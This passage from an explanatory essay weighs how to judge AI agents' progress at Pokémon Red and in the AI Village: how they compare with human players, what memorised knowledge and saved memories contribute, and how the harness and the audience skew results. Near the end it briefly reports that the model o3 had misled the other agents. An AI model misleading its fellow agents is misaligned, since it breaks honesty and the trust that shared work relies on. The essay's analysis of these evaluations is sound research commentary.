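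Memorised knowledge can't explain most of the progress since early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already memorised a good deal about Pokémon Red and still won only three badges. Newer models may have memorised more detail, and some may have been trained on accounts of their predecessors' mistakes, but they are also much better at acting on that knowledge.

### Which human to compare with

Whether Claude was slower than a person depends on which people it is compared with. Bradshaw's figure of 26 hours to finish Pokémon Red leaves out most people who gave up, as well as those who would never have started.

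The commenter who disputed this in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* had once been stuck in the first room and quoted other players with similar stories. One had mistaken the exit of Viridian Forest for a wall. Another, as a child, had assumed the game was lost when their team fainted in Mt. Moon, and had deleted the saved file. Claude similarly deleted its notes after losing a battle in the same cave. The commenter added that adults who don't play video games often get stuck in the tutorial, because games rely on conventions that experienced players no longer notice.

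A reader who had helped test games before release added that games feel intuitive to people because developers keep watching where players get stuck and fixing those places. Nobody has done this for language models. Another reader thought the fair comparison was a person who had read everything on the internet about the game, and someone replied that this person should also have no hands or eyes.

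Bradshaw recalled finishing Red in about 26 hours as a child, and another commenter pointed out that Pokémon was designed for children. The original critic conceded that "worse than a 9-year-old" would have been a reasonable description of Claude, and objected mainly to the comparison with a six-year-old. The critic also noted that a stuck child can ask a parent for help, which Claude couldn't do on the stream.

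The dispute hardly affects the conclusion for the early runs. At Claude 3.7's usual pace, its third public run would have taken about 800 hours to win three badges. A beginner could be many times slower than Bradshaw's average and still finish first. The dispute matters much more for Fable 5, whose reported 50 hours would be slow for a keen player but might be quick for somebody who had never used a Game Boy.

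The PokéAgent Challenge has the advantage of measuring people and agents on the same stretch of game. Even there, the average players took more than four times as long as the best speedrunner, and the winning agent was slower than the speedrunner but faster than the average players.

### The Village as evidence

The AI Village has no walkthrough to memorise, but its results are even harder to attribute to a model, because each model runs as a single copy with its own history. When Claude Opus 4.5 outpaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late 2025, Sonnet had been in the Village since April and Opus had only just arrived. Sonnet's months of saved memories might have helped it by recording how its accounts worked, or they might have slowed it down with old habits. A simple test would have been to give a fresh copy of Sonnet the same goals.

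The agents also affect one another's results. An agent may do worse than it could alone, as when o3's contact list delayed the others, or better, as in the games contest.

The Village's harness probably makes its agents look less capable than they are. In the Pokémon streams, developers added tools to make up for the models' weaknesses, but the Village's agents mostly have to use a computer as a person would. Tekofsky gives the example of an agent that could easily send email through a direct software connection but struggles with the buttons in Gmail. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure to list a product in its shop is therefore mainly evidence of how well it can click through a website, and only weak evidence of whether it could have run a business.

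Viewers distort the results in the other direction. The organisers describe the agents' later achievements, such as the merchandise sales and the newsletter, as almost fully autonomous. That fairly describes how the agents made the products, but not how they found customers and readers. The agents started with an audience already fascinated by them, which an ordinary new shop or newsletter doesn't have.

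The Village's setup also changed as its models improved. By the end of 2025 the agents ran for more hours each day, had stricter instructions and no longer worked with o3, which had misled them. Some of the improvement in their honesty and focus may therefore be due to the organisers' changes rather than to better models.
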